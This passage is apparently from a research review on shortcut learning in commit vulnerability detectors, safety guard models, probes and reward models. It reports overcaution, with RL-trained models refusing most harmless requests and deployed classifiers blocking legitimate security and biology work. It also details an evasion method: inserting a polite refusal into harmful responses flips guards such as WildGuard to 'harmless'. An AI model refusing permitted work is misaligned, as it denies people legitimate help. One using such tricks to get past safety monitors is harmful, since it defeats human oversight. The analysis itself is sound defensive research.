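In their artificial data, the intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how well the shortcut feature predicted it, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by up to 64. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. They relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if it was sufficiently more available. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature, while linear models had little.

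The researchers also derived a formula for a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer, which is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's scale, which stands for availability, and μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes, which determines predictivity. In the commit example, the message is right 95% of the time, which gives a μ of 1.64, and the code is right 70% of the time, which gives a μ of 0.52. The code would therefore have to be more than three times as available as the message before such a network became more sensitive to the code. The formula is only a rough guide to commit classifiers, which are far more complicated. Still, it shows that commits are a poor place to look for a bias toward available features, because the message is probably both more available and more predictive than the code, and either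 property could explain why a model follows it.

In a more realistic test, Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of birds by species group, while the background, land or water, also predicted the label to varying degrees. The networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in unusual settings, which suggests that the background had been easier to extract than the bird.

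It is hard to measure a feature's availability independently of its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the researchers strengthened that correlation. Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature easy. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of the decision boundary, Hermann and colleagues change the feature's scale, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) counts the bits a model has to combine.

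For a pretrained language model, availability also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering et al. found that a feature's influence after fine-tuning can be predicted from how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. A word such as "overflow" in a commit message should be easy to extract and well supported by the fine-tuning data.

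A preference for simple features can also be reasonable. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a learner minimizes the combined length of its rule and the information needed to correct the rule's predictions. On this account, more training data will move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only if better predictions shorten the corrections by more than the complex feature lengthens the rule. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks followed the predicted sequence.

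In the commit example, the code signal alone would lower the loss by about 0.12 bits per commit compared with random guessing. Once the learner has the message, adding the code lowers the loss by only about 0.02 bits. So the message removes roughly four fifths of the incentive to learn the code, even though it doesn't make the code harder to read.

### A ranking of feature strength

A feature-strength study from August 2026 tested language models' preference for easy features more directly. Its basic experiment used two features that always occurred together in training. For example, one class contained only Spanish passages with code and the other only English prose, so a classifier could separate them perfectly by language or by the presence of code. When the classifier was then given Spanish prose and English passages with code, where the two rules disagree, it classified them by language.

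Both features predicted the label perfectly during training, so a difference in predictivity could not determine which one the model relied on. This makes the study a much cleaner test of ease of extraction than the commit data can provide.

The researchers tested 37 features, each with two values. The features included surface marks such as capital letters or a particular emoji, style such as formality and hedging, and content such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The researchers trained on each of the 663 usable pairs in both orientations, which made 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish went with code in one contest and with prose in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the labels.

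The researchers fine-tuned their main model, a small language model called Qwen3-1.7B, on each pair. They also trained two kinds of probe on the original model's activations. One used the average over the whole passage, and the other used the activations at the point where the model was about to answer.

They measured the margin of each contest as the classifier's log-odds, averaged over the two unfamiliar combinations. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. They then looked for a single strength score for each feature, so that the difference between two scores would predict the margin, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

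A single score per feature was enough to predict which of two features would win in most pairs. Scores calculated with one pair left out predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. In fine-tuned models, when one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time.

Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model classified an unemotional passage about the tides by its tone, although every sentence in it was false. Harmfulness became stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, but the other safety features improved less.

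The weakness of the lying feature is informative because no particular word marks a lie, so a reader has to compare the passage's claims with the facts. Deciding whether a diff fixes a security flaw is probably more like detecting lies than recognising Spanish, since the reader has to work out what the program would do. However, the study did not test commit messages against code changes. Its "code" feature only meant that a passage contained some code, so the finding that language was stronger than code is not evidence that English messages are stronger than evidence in a diff.

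For probes, there is a simple explanation of which feature wins. Let **a** be the change in average activations between English and Spanish, and **b** the change between prose and code. The two training classes differ by **a** + **b**, so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in that direction. For Spanish prose, where the features conflict, the score depends on

(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

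The probe therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. This explanation matched the measured strengths well for probes but much less closely for fine-tuned models. Some planted strings, for instance, influenced fine-tuning much more than their effect on the activations would suggest.

Fine-tuned models also responded better to instructions than probes did. When the prompt named the intended feature, such as the number of specific figures in a passage, fine-tuned models usually shifted towards that feature. In the larger model, this helped even with lying. Probes hardly shifted, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected its activations. Making a losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models by an average of 3.7 units of log-odds, compared with 0.22 for probes.

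This suggests a simple experiment for commits. A researcher could fine-tune a detector with the instruction to judge only whether the code change repairs a flaw, then swap the commit messages and see whether its predictions still follow them. The instruction might help if the diff contains evidence of the repair and the model can read it, but it couldn't help if the diff lacks that evidence.

Breaking the correlation in the training data also worked, but not always. In one series of experiments, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations of features, labelled according to the weaker feature. The classifier then classified the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the stronger feature had led by more than about 12.7 units, and most failures involved safety features such as lying.

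A single score does not fully predict which feature a model learns. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to classify by mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead, the model learned to classify by confidence, and they could not explain why. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs with two closely matched features, the model learned neither and gave the same answer for almost every input.

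The study's main author acknowledges that an automated AI research system carried out part of the work and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. The greatest worry is the process that generated the passages, which the author only spot-checked. The ranking held up fairly well in other models and with other training methods, so a simple coding error is less likely to explain all of it. But most of these checks used similar machine-written passages, so they don't remove the main worry.

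### Cues in reinforcement learning

In the feature-strength study, the cue and the label always went together. Real cues are less reliable, and *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correlation a cue needs before a model learns it. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful outputs, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which is more useful for the mathematics.

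The researchers gave the factual questions an irrelevant cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched. They repeated the training with weaker correlations, in which more of the questions with the cue were mathematics problems.

| Share of cued training questions that went with search | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue |
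|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

The effect was clear at 80% and absent at 70%. An ideal learner would ignore the cue at any level, because the question itself shows whether it is a mathematics problem. So the model relied on the cue beyond its predictive value. The reward allowed this because it depended only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search did not lower it if the answer was right.

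The threshold comes from one cue and one model, with a single training run at each level, so it may not hold in general. A commit detector might still rely on messages that are right less than 80% of the time.

Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue's meaning matters as well as its frequency. A tag that imitated a web index raised the search rate on simpler mathematics problems from 0.9% to 40.1%, but tags associated with programming raised the rate on the factual questions by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model seems to have learned a link more easily when it fitted what the model already knew. The same is probably true of the link between "overflow" and security.

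Shortcuts also formed only for the tool the model was learning to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training but hardly changed on the mathematics problems, and cues attached to those problems did not make it use Python unnecessarily. The researchers infer that a model has to become competent at a task before it can learn a shortcut for it.

Safety training gives some idea of the order in which a model learns different cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, as reinforcement learning taught them to refuse harmful requests. Over the first 40 training steps, refusals depended increasingly on the chat template, the standard markers around a user's request. Between steps 40 and 100, this dependence weakened, but refusals of harmless requests rose,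 apparently because the requests contained words such as "exploit". After about 100 steps, the rewards were close to their maximum and the learning signal had faded.

The final model was very cautious. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.7% of harmless requests before training and 74.3% afterwards. Removing the template lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but it still refused many of them, so the format was only part of what it had learned.

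Liu and colleagues offer simplicity bias as an intuition for this sequence. The timing is consistent with it, since a fixed template is easier to detect than a range of sensitive words, and both are easier to detect than a user's intention. The fading signal resembles gradient starvation, in which a model already gets almost the full reward by using an easy feature, so there is little pressure to learn anything harder. But the training curves show only when each behaviour appeared, not whether the model switched from one internal rule to another.

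Their remedy suggests that predictivity is part of the explanation. They wrote harmless requests that contained the same sensitive words as harmful ones, added them to the training data, and trained the model to respond consistently when it could not see the template. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 31.0%, but stayed at 70.0% without the new requests. The sensitive words were as easy to recognise as before, but they were less reliable predictors of whether the model should refuse. The weighted success rate against harmful requests fell slightly, from 99.9% to 97.1%.

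### What the commit data support

The message's predictive advantage has the strongest support, because it appears on every split and even in a very simple model. On the random split, the word-count baseline in the later version of the Lübeck study had an F1 of 0.78 on full commits, 0.79 on messages and 0.62 on code without comments. The baseline is linear, and linear models had little shortcut bias in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, so the familiar pattern doesn't require a network that prefers easy features. However, the baseline can't use evidence that depends on the structure of the code, so its scores don't show how much of that evidence the diffs contain.

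A comparison with Shah and colleagues' experiments helps to rule out one version of the simplicity account. When Shah and colleagues removed the easy feature, their networks learned the hard ones perfectly, but Loose and colleagues' models still did badly without the message. These code-only models never saw a message that could have crowded out the code, so their poor results must have another cause.

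Part of the cause is missing evidence, since more than half of the missed fixes in the CVE-confirmed set had no decisive signal in the diff. These models also have trouble using the code. The two models in the ablation, CodeBERT and CodeT5-Large, had no C or C++ code in their pretraining data, but that alone doesn't explain their weakness, because a CodeBERT variant pretrained on C++ was not measurably better. In the later version of the paper, the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next clearly outperformed the small models, especially on CVE-confirmed fixes.

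The larger model's advantage could have come from its longer input limit, since about 36% of diffs exceed the 512-token limit of many of the smaller models. To check, Loose and colleagues retrained it with diffs cut to 512 tokens, and its average results changed by less than a third of their standard deviation. The larger model probably made better use of the same evidence, though its training data may also have included some of these commits.

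Models most likely follow the message because it predicts the label better than the code does. The code probably predicts the label poorly both because it lacks some of the evidence and because the models can't extract all the evidence it contains. None of the commit results shows that full-commit models favour the message more than its predictive value justifies, though they may, given how common that bias is in other experiments. But CodeT5-Large seems to have made the opposite error, relying too much on the diff, which apparently misled it on unfamiliar projects.

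### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would make the message and the code equally reliable, as Hermann and colleagues did with their artificial features. It would first need diffs that contain the decisive evidence, so that missing evidence could not affect the result. Researchers could start with simple repairs, such as an added check on input length, and similar edits that repair nothing. Experts would label each change from the code and its surroundings without seeing the message, which would also avoid label circularity.

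Next, they would train a code-only model and measure its accuracy on new commits, say 80%. They would replace some of the messages with messages from other commits in the same project until a message-only model was also right 80% of the time. Finally, they would train a full-commit model on this data and test it on commits where the code-only and message-only models disagree.

A model that weighted the cues only by their reliability would follow each about half the time. If it followed the message in nearly every conflict, that would be good evidence that it prefers features that are easy to extract. The researchers could then make the messages less reliable and see when the model started following the code. If the message were right 70% of the time and the code 80%, an ideal learner would follow the code with 63% confidence, again assuming the cues are independent, while a model strongly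 biased toward the message would keep following it.

When the cues are not independent, researchers could also train a small classifier to combine the two single-input models' scores, and use it as a baseline for the full-commit model's decisions. If the full-commit model relies more on the message than this classifier does, the excess would correspond to the shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues define.

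To measure the effect of missing evidence, the researchers would repeat the training with equally reliable messages but with diffs whose decisive evidence lies in another file. If the model relied on the message much more in this second series, missing evidence would be an important cause of that reliance. They could then add the relevant code from the other file. If the code-only model could use it but the full-commit model still ignored it, the message would be keeping the model from learning to use evidence it was able to use. If neither model could use it, the problem would be their ability to read code, and changing the messages would not solve it.

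## Shortcuts in safety classifiers trained on labelled data

Researchers added a misleading cue to the input of each trained guard model and counted how often the model's classification changed, a test much like the message swaps suggested for commit detectors. The results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than those of any commit experiment.

### How refusals became a sign of safety

A guard model that checks responses needs to train on both harmful and harmless ones. Developers often get the harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful responses from models without it, which comply. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the results in two widely used datasets. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

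| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled harmless. A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix examples and 93% of those from GR-Train.

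This rule is reasonable for most responses. A plain refusal gives the user nothing dangerous, so refusal wording is real evidence that a response is harmless, just as an accurate commit message is real evidence of what a code change does. The rule fails when a response contains a refusal but also supplies the harmful material. WildGuardMix has no such examples, so a guard trained on it would never have been penalized in training for following the rule.

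### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by inserting a short, polite refusal into harmful responses. They left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful". They tried three refusals and three control sentences, which introduced the answer, mentioned safety or stated an unrelated fact. They needed the controls because any added sentence might slightly change a guard's output.

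The main test used 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix. The last two columns of the table give the share of these responses for which at least one of the three sentences, when added to the start, changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Training data | Caught before editing | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
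| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
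| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses before the refusals were added, so the refusals overturned more than half of its correct detections. One of the three refusals was enough to produce the whole effect. With that refusal added, WildGuard would catch about 30% of harmful responses, unless the refusal also caused it to detect some that it had missed.

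WildGuard changed its verdict more often when a sentence expressed a refusal more completely. A fragment of the sentence that did not refuse anything changed no verdicts, a two-word partial refusal changed 4.6%, a full refusal 21.4%, and a full refusal with an apology 37.7%. The guard was therefore doing more than simple keyword matching, and it seems to have given the sentence's meaning far too much weight.

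One possible explanation is that the guard misclassified the whole response as a refusal. Feng and colleagues could check this because some guards also label whether a response refuses or complies. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm label, it also changed the refusal label 62% of the time. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was only 19%. In the remaining cases, the guard still classified the response as complying with a harmful request but now labelled it harmless.

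The position of the refusal made little difference. On a second test set, from Aegis2, refusals changed WildGuard's verdict on 54.8% of harmful responses when placed at the start and 59.4% when placed at the end.

The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional machine-written safe responses, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer topic. These responses are consistent with the rule that refusals are harmless, but they probably helped because a guard could no longer recognise most safe responses by looking for a refusal and had to learn something else.

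However, the guards also differ in their underlying models, size and training methods, so the comparison cannot prove that the data caused the difference. A researcher could test this by training the same guard twice, once on WildGuardMix as it is and once with harmful responses that contain refusals.

### Switching off the parts that follow the cue

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without changing their weights, leaving out the two Aegis2 guards because those had little to repair. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers searched each model for a small set of heads and neurons to switch off permanently.

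For most guards, the search used 150 ordinary examples and 300 harmful responses containing refusals that had caused the guard to misclassify them. It divided the guard's components into a larger group that had to reproduce its normal verdicts on the ordinary examples and a smaller group that had to reproduce its mistakes. For the GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning first, the researchers instead compared refusals that caused mistakes with refusals that did not. The smaller group, which was then switched off, made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

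On WildGuardTest, the average share of verdicts changed by a refusal at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The search had used only refusals at the start, but the average for refusals at the end also fell, from 12.2% to 2.8%. On BeaverTails, which the search did not use, the average for refusals at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The guards' average F1 on unedited WildGuardTest responses hardly changed, and the guards that report refusals could still recognise genuine ones.

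The repair may have done less than these numbers suggest, because it also made most of the guards more likely to call a response harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful responses after the repair, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly, so its precision must have dropped from about 70% to 56%. A guard that is more likely to call responses harmful is also less likely to change that verdict, whether or not it still uses the shortcut. WildGuard shifted less, with precision falling from about 87% to 81%, while its share of changed verdicts fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. A fair comparison would lower the original guard's threshold until it flagged as many responses as the repaired one, then test both with the same refusals.

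WildGuard meets the four conditions for a Clever Hans diagnosis fairly well. The cue and the label have a common source, since both depended largely on which model wrote the response. A stock refusal should also be easier to recognise than harmfulness, which was one of the weakest features in the feature-strength study. WildGuardTest comes from the same benchmark as the training data, and WildGuard's F1 of 0.76 on it did not reveal the problem. The cue stops predicting the label whenever a response both refuses and complies. How often this happens in normal use is unknown, but someone who knows about the shortcut could try to elicit such responses.

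### Probes for malicious prompts

Guard models are themselves language models, so running one on every message takes a lot of compute. A probe needs much less because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Several research groups have reported probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, repeated this result and then tested the probes on new data. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on the last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one collection of malicious prompts, and they held out 20% of the prompts for testing. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was above 98%.

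The next table shows results for probes trained on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of malicious questions. Dolly also contains harmless instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests.

| Model that supplied the activations | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
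|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Six of the seven probes flagged the harmful HarmBench prompts less often than the harmless Dolly prompts. A badly placed threshold would not normally cause this reversal on its own, though it would make a probe miss harmful prompts. The probes must have learned something that tended to give the new harmless prompts higher harm scores than the new harmful ones. Probes trained on a different malicious collection, BeaverTailsEval, did better but still flagged at most 43% of the harmful prompts in either new collection.

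The form of the prompts may explain this. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, and ForbiddenQuestions mostly of questions. A probe could separate the two almost perfectly by detecting questions. HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain commands, so this probe would classify their prompts as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their broader conclusion that the probes had learned the style of particular datasets.

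They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases, on the same data. Accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This high accuracy is only a warning sign, as it was for the message-only commit models. The failures on new collections are better evidence that the probes relied on surface cues.

### Separating phrasing from meaning

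Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by asking GPT-4o to rewrite malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. In their example, a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious, depending on the model and the training data.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase these harmless prompts with different sentence patterns. The probes correctly accepted between 83% and 100% of the paraphrases, compared with 21% to 37% of the original versions. The researchers concluded that probes rely on instruction patterns, such as typical wording and sentence structure, rather than harmfulness.

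Their instructions to GPT-4o make this conclusion less certain. They asked for harmless substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words. One example changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model might reasonably read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", and people sometimes misspell words to disguise a harmful request. The two words may also share tokens. So the rewriting preserved more than the phrasing, and it may have left some of the harmful meaning in some prompts.

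When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, it rearranged the sentences, but it may also have replaced odd phrases with natural ones and written in a style that resembled the harmless training data. Any of these changes could have made the probes accept the prompts.

The study also lacks an important control, because the researchers paraphrased the harmless rewrites but not the original malicious prompts. If the probes had accepted the paraphrased malicious prompts too, phrasing would be the best explanation. If the probes had still flagged them, they must have been using the meaning or some other cue that survived the paraphrase.

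In a separate test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The questions come from XSTest, a published set of harmless prompts, so they avoid the problem of odd substitutes. The probes in the earlier tests flagged only 5% to 21% of Dolly's prompts. But if probes tend to flag questions, some of the difference may come from the question form rather than the alarming words. Harmless questions without such words would have been a useful comparison.

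The experiments therefore show convincingly that these probes did not learn a general rule for harmfulness, but not how much of the failure came from phrasing, vocabulary or the subject of the prompts. They also do not justify Wang and colleagues' claim that superficial learning is inherent to probing. The researchers tried three kinds of classifier and activations from three layers, but always trained on malicious and harmless prompts from different collections. Nothing in such data would lead even an excellent method to learn meaning rather than style. A fairer test of the method would add natural, harmless prompts in the style of the malicious ones to the training data.

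The language models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was malicious. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in two harmless and two malicious collections. This suggests that the models could recognise harmfulness even though the probes had not learned to detect it. But the reported scores cover only the original prompts, not the harmless rewrites, so we can't tell whether direct questioning avoids the same mistake.

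The evidence for a Clever Hans diagnosis is strong here, though the exact cue is uncertain. Each prompt was labelled according to the collection it came from, so a collection's style could predict the label. Surface cues were easy to use, since probes on the first layer's activations already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. The link between style and label also held in the familiar test set, but it broke for prompts from other sources.

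### Larger classifiers and classifiers that reason

In the three guard families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, refusals affected the larger guards less. Averaged over two test sets and three positions for the refusal, refusals changed the smaller guard's verdict 6 to 7.5 percentage points more often than the larger guard's. Model size made no consistent difference to the probes. Probes built on Llama 3.1 70B flagged fewer HarmBench prompts than those built on the 8B version, whichever malicious collection they were trained on.

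Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably protect the guards. Both GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning, yet refusals changed 16% and 22% of their verdicts. The 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard also reasons and was much less affected, but so was the Nemotron guard that answers directly. The two Nemotron guards have related training data, which probably matters more here than whether they reason.

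Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found a different shortcut in classifiers that answer a written question. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer with a single token, 1 for yes or 0 for no. A model trained only to detect requests for help with cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too, although the question was still only about cyberattacks. They call this overflowing. When they asked a trained model whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the harmful cyber conversations, although it would have answered correctly before training. They call this sticking.

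Both failures make sense because the question never changed during training on a single task, so a model could ignore it and still get every answer right. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

Martin and Roger also found that models classified better when they could reason first. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on single-token answers about cyber harm even improved the verdicts it later gave after reasoning. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, rose from 0.84 to 0.94. This is good evidence that reasoning makes classifiers more accurate, but they could do well on ordinary test data and still depend on surface cues.

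Their training data would be a useful place to look for such cues. The researchers removed refusals from the chemical dataset and had the model that wrote harmful cyber conversations comply with every request. A guard trained on these conversations could not learn from them that refusals are harmless, but the conversations also included no examples of harmful responses that contain a refusal.

The cyber dataset's written rules create a harder problem. They list signs that a request should be blocked, such as the active language of an attack, and signs that it should be allowed, such as educational framing or a mention of the user's own system. A classifier that relies on this language is following the rules. Users often describe their tasks honestly, but the classifier usually can't check whether they have.

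### False positives in deployed classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for detecting dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Users soon complained about fallbacks on harmless technical questions. These false positives resemble the alarming-word problem that the probes had, but they could also result from a deliberate choice.

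*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic's classifiers block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It later trained a new cyber classifier to stop one technique for bypassing the safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

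Anthropic separately lists what the cyber classifiers should allow, including debugging, managing patches and fixing simple or known vulnerabilities. Blocking a programmer who asks for help with an ordinary security fix would therefore probably be a false positive.

Biology is a clearer example of how policy can produce false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, made new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Because the rules and the data changed together, we can't tell from this figure how many of the earlier blocks were classifier mistakes and how many were correct applications of a very broad rule.

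In a small test by the pseudonymous author seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The classifier may have blocked school biology more often than virology because it doesn't understand which topics are dangerous, or the difference of four questions may be chance. A classifier that correctly followed an instruction to block nearly all biology would probably also produce this overall pattern.

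The most widely quoted number comes from Anthropic, which reported fallbacks in under 5% of all sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) explained, that figure includes blocks of harmful requests, so it is not a false positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as one and said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in testing. Terms such as "CVE" frequently caused a fallback.

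The two observations are compatible. If 2% of sessions concerned security and half of those triggered a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate, even though security professionals would be interrupted in half their sessions. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how often fallbacks affect the people most likely to use the sensitive words for legitimate reasons.

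Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch, but still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5, another of its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI's classifiers cause similar problems. OpenAI warned when it introduced a program for trusted cybersecurity users that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its policies and classifiers.

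None of these documents shows whether the deployed classifiers rely on shortcuts. A researcher could test this by writing pairs of harmless requests for the same thing, one with a term such as "exploit" or "CVE" and one with a plain description. A classifier with a wide safety margin should treat both requests alike because their subject and risk are the same. If a classifier blocked mainly the versions with the technical term, that would be good evidence of a shortcut.

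### Where the commit analogy holds and where it fails

Guards and probes resemble commit detectors in that the process that collected or labelled their training examples also linked an easy cue to the label. The analogy is weaker when it comes to missing evidence. Commit detectors often fail without the message because the diff doesn't contain enough information. A harmful response usually contains the harmful material itself, so missing information doesn't explain why a guard changes its verdict when a refusal is added. Requests are more like diffs. Anthropic notes that for the riskier kinds of legitimate security work, the difference between proper and harmful use lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a classifier may have no reliable way to determine from the request alone.

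People also react to safety classifiers more directly than to commit detectors. Developers adapt their commit messages to hide information from human attackers, and *PatchSeeker* (2025) gives an example that consists only of the reference "[SECURITY-3037]". These developers probably never see a detector's verdict, but someone who wants harmful help from an AI system can see that a request was blocked, reword it and try again.

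A failure that was rare in past data can become common once users have a reason to seek it out. If 1% of harmful responses contained the refusal that worked best against WildGuard, its detection rate would fall only from 67.4% to about 67.0%, a drop that an ordinary test could easily miss. If users learned to produce that refusal every time, the rate would fall to about 30%. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide for a safety classifier, although the frequency of silent fixes in past data is a reasonable guide to the near future for a commit detector.

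Which cues are safe to use also depends on how users can adapt. A user may be able to add a refusal to a response without making it any less useful, so a guard should give that cue little weight. Asking for help with a dangerous virus without mentioning biology is much harder, so rewording alone won't easily defeat a classifier that blocks the whole subject, though such a classifier will frustrate many harmless users. Anthropic defends its safety margin on similar grounds, arguing that many attempts to evade the classifiers succeed only with requests that were probably harmless anyway.

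## Shortcuts in reward models

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model picks the better response, and the reward model learns to give it the higher score. This setup rules out some of the shortcuts that commit classifiers can learn. But developers use the scores to train other models, so a small error in them can do far more harm than it would in a classifier.

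### What the pairwise formula leaves out

Let x be the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the two responses, and r(x, y) the score of a response. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the toy detector. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose the first response. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability the model assigns to the raters' actual choices.

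Only the difference between the scores matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out a consequence. Suppose we add a term c(x), which depends only on the prompt, to every score. Then

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses does not change the predicted probability, the training loss or the ranking of the responses, because the amount cancels. A reward model that gave every answer about biology five extra points would fit the data equally well, so recognising the subject would not lower its training loss.

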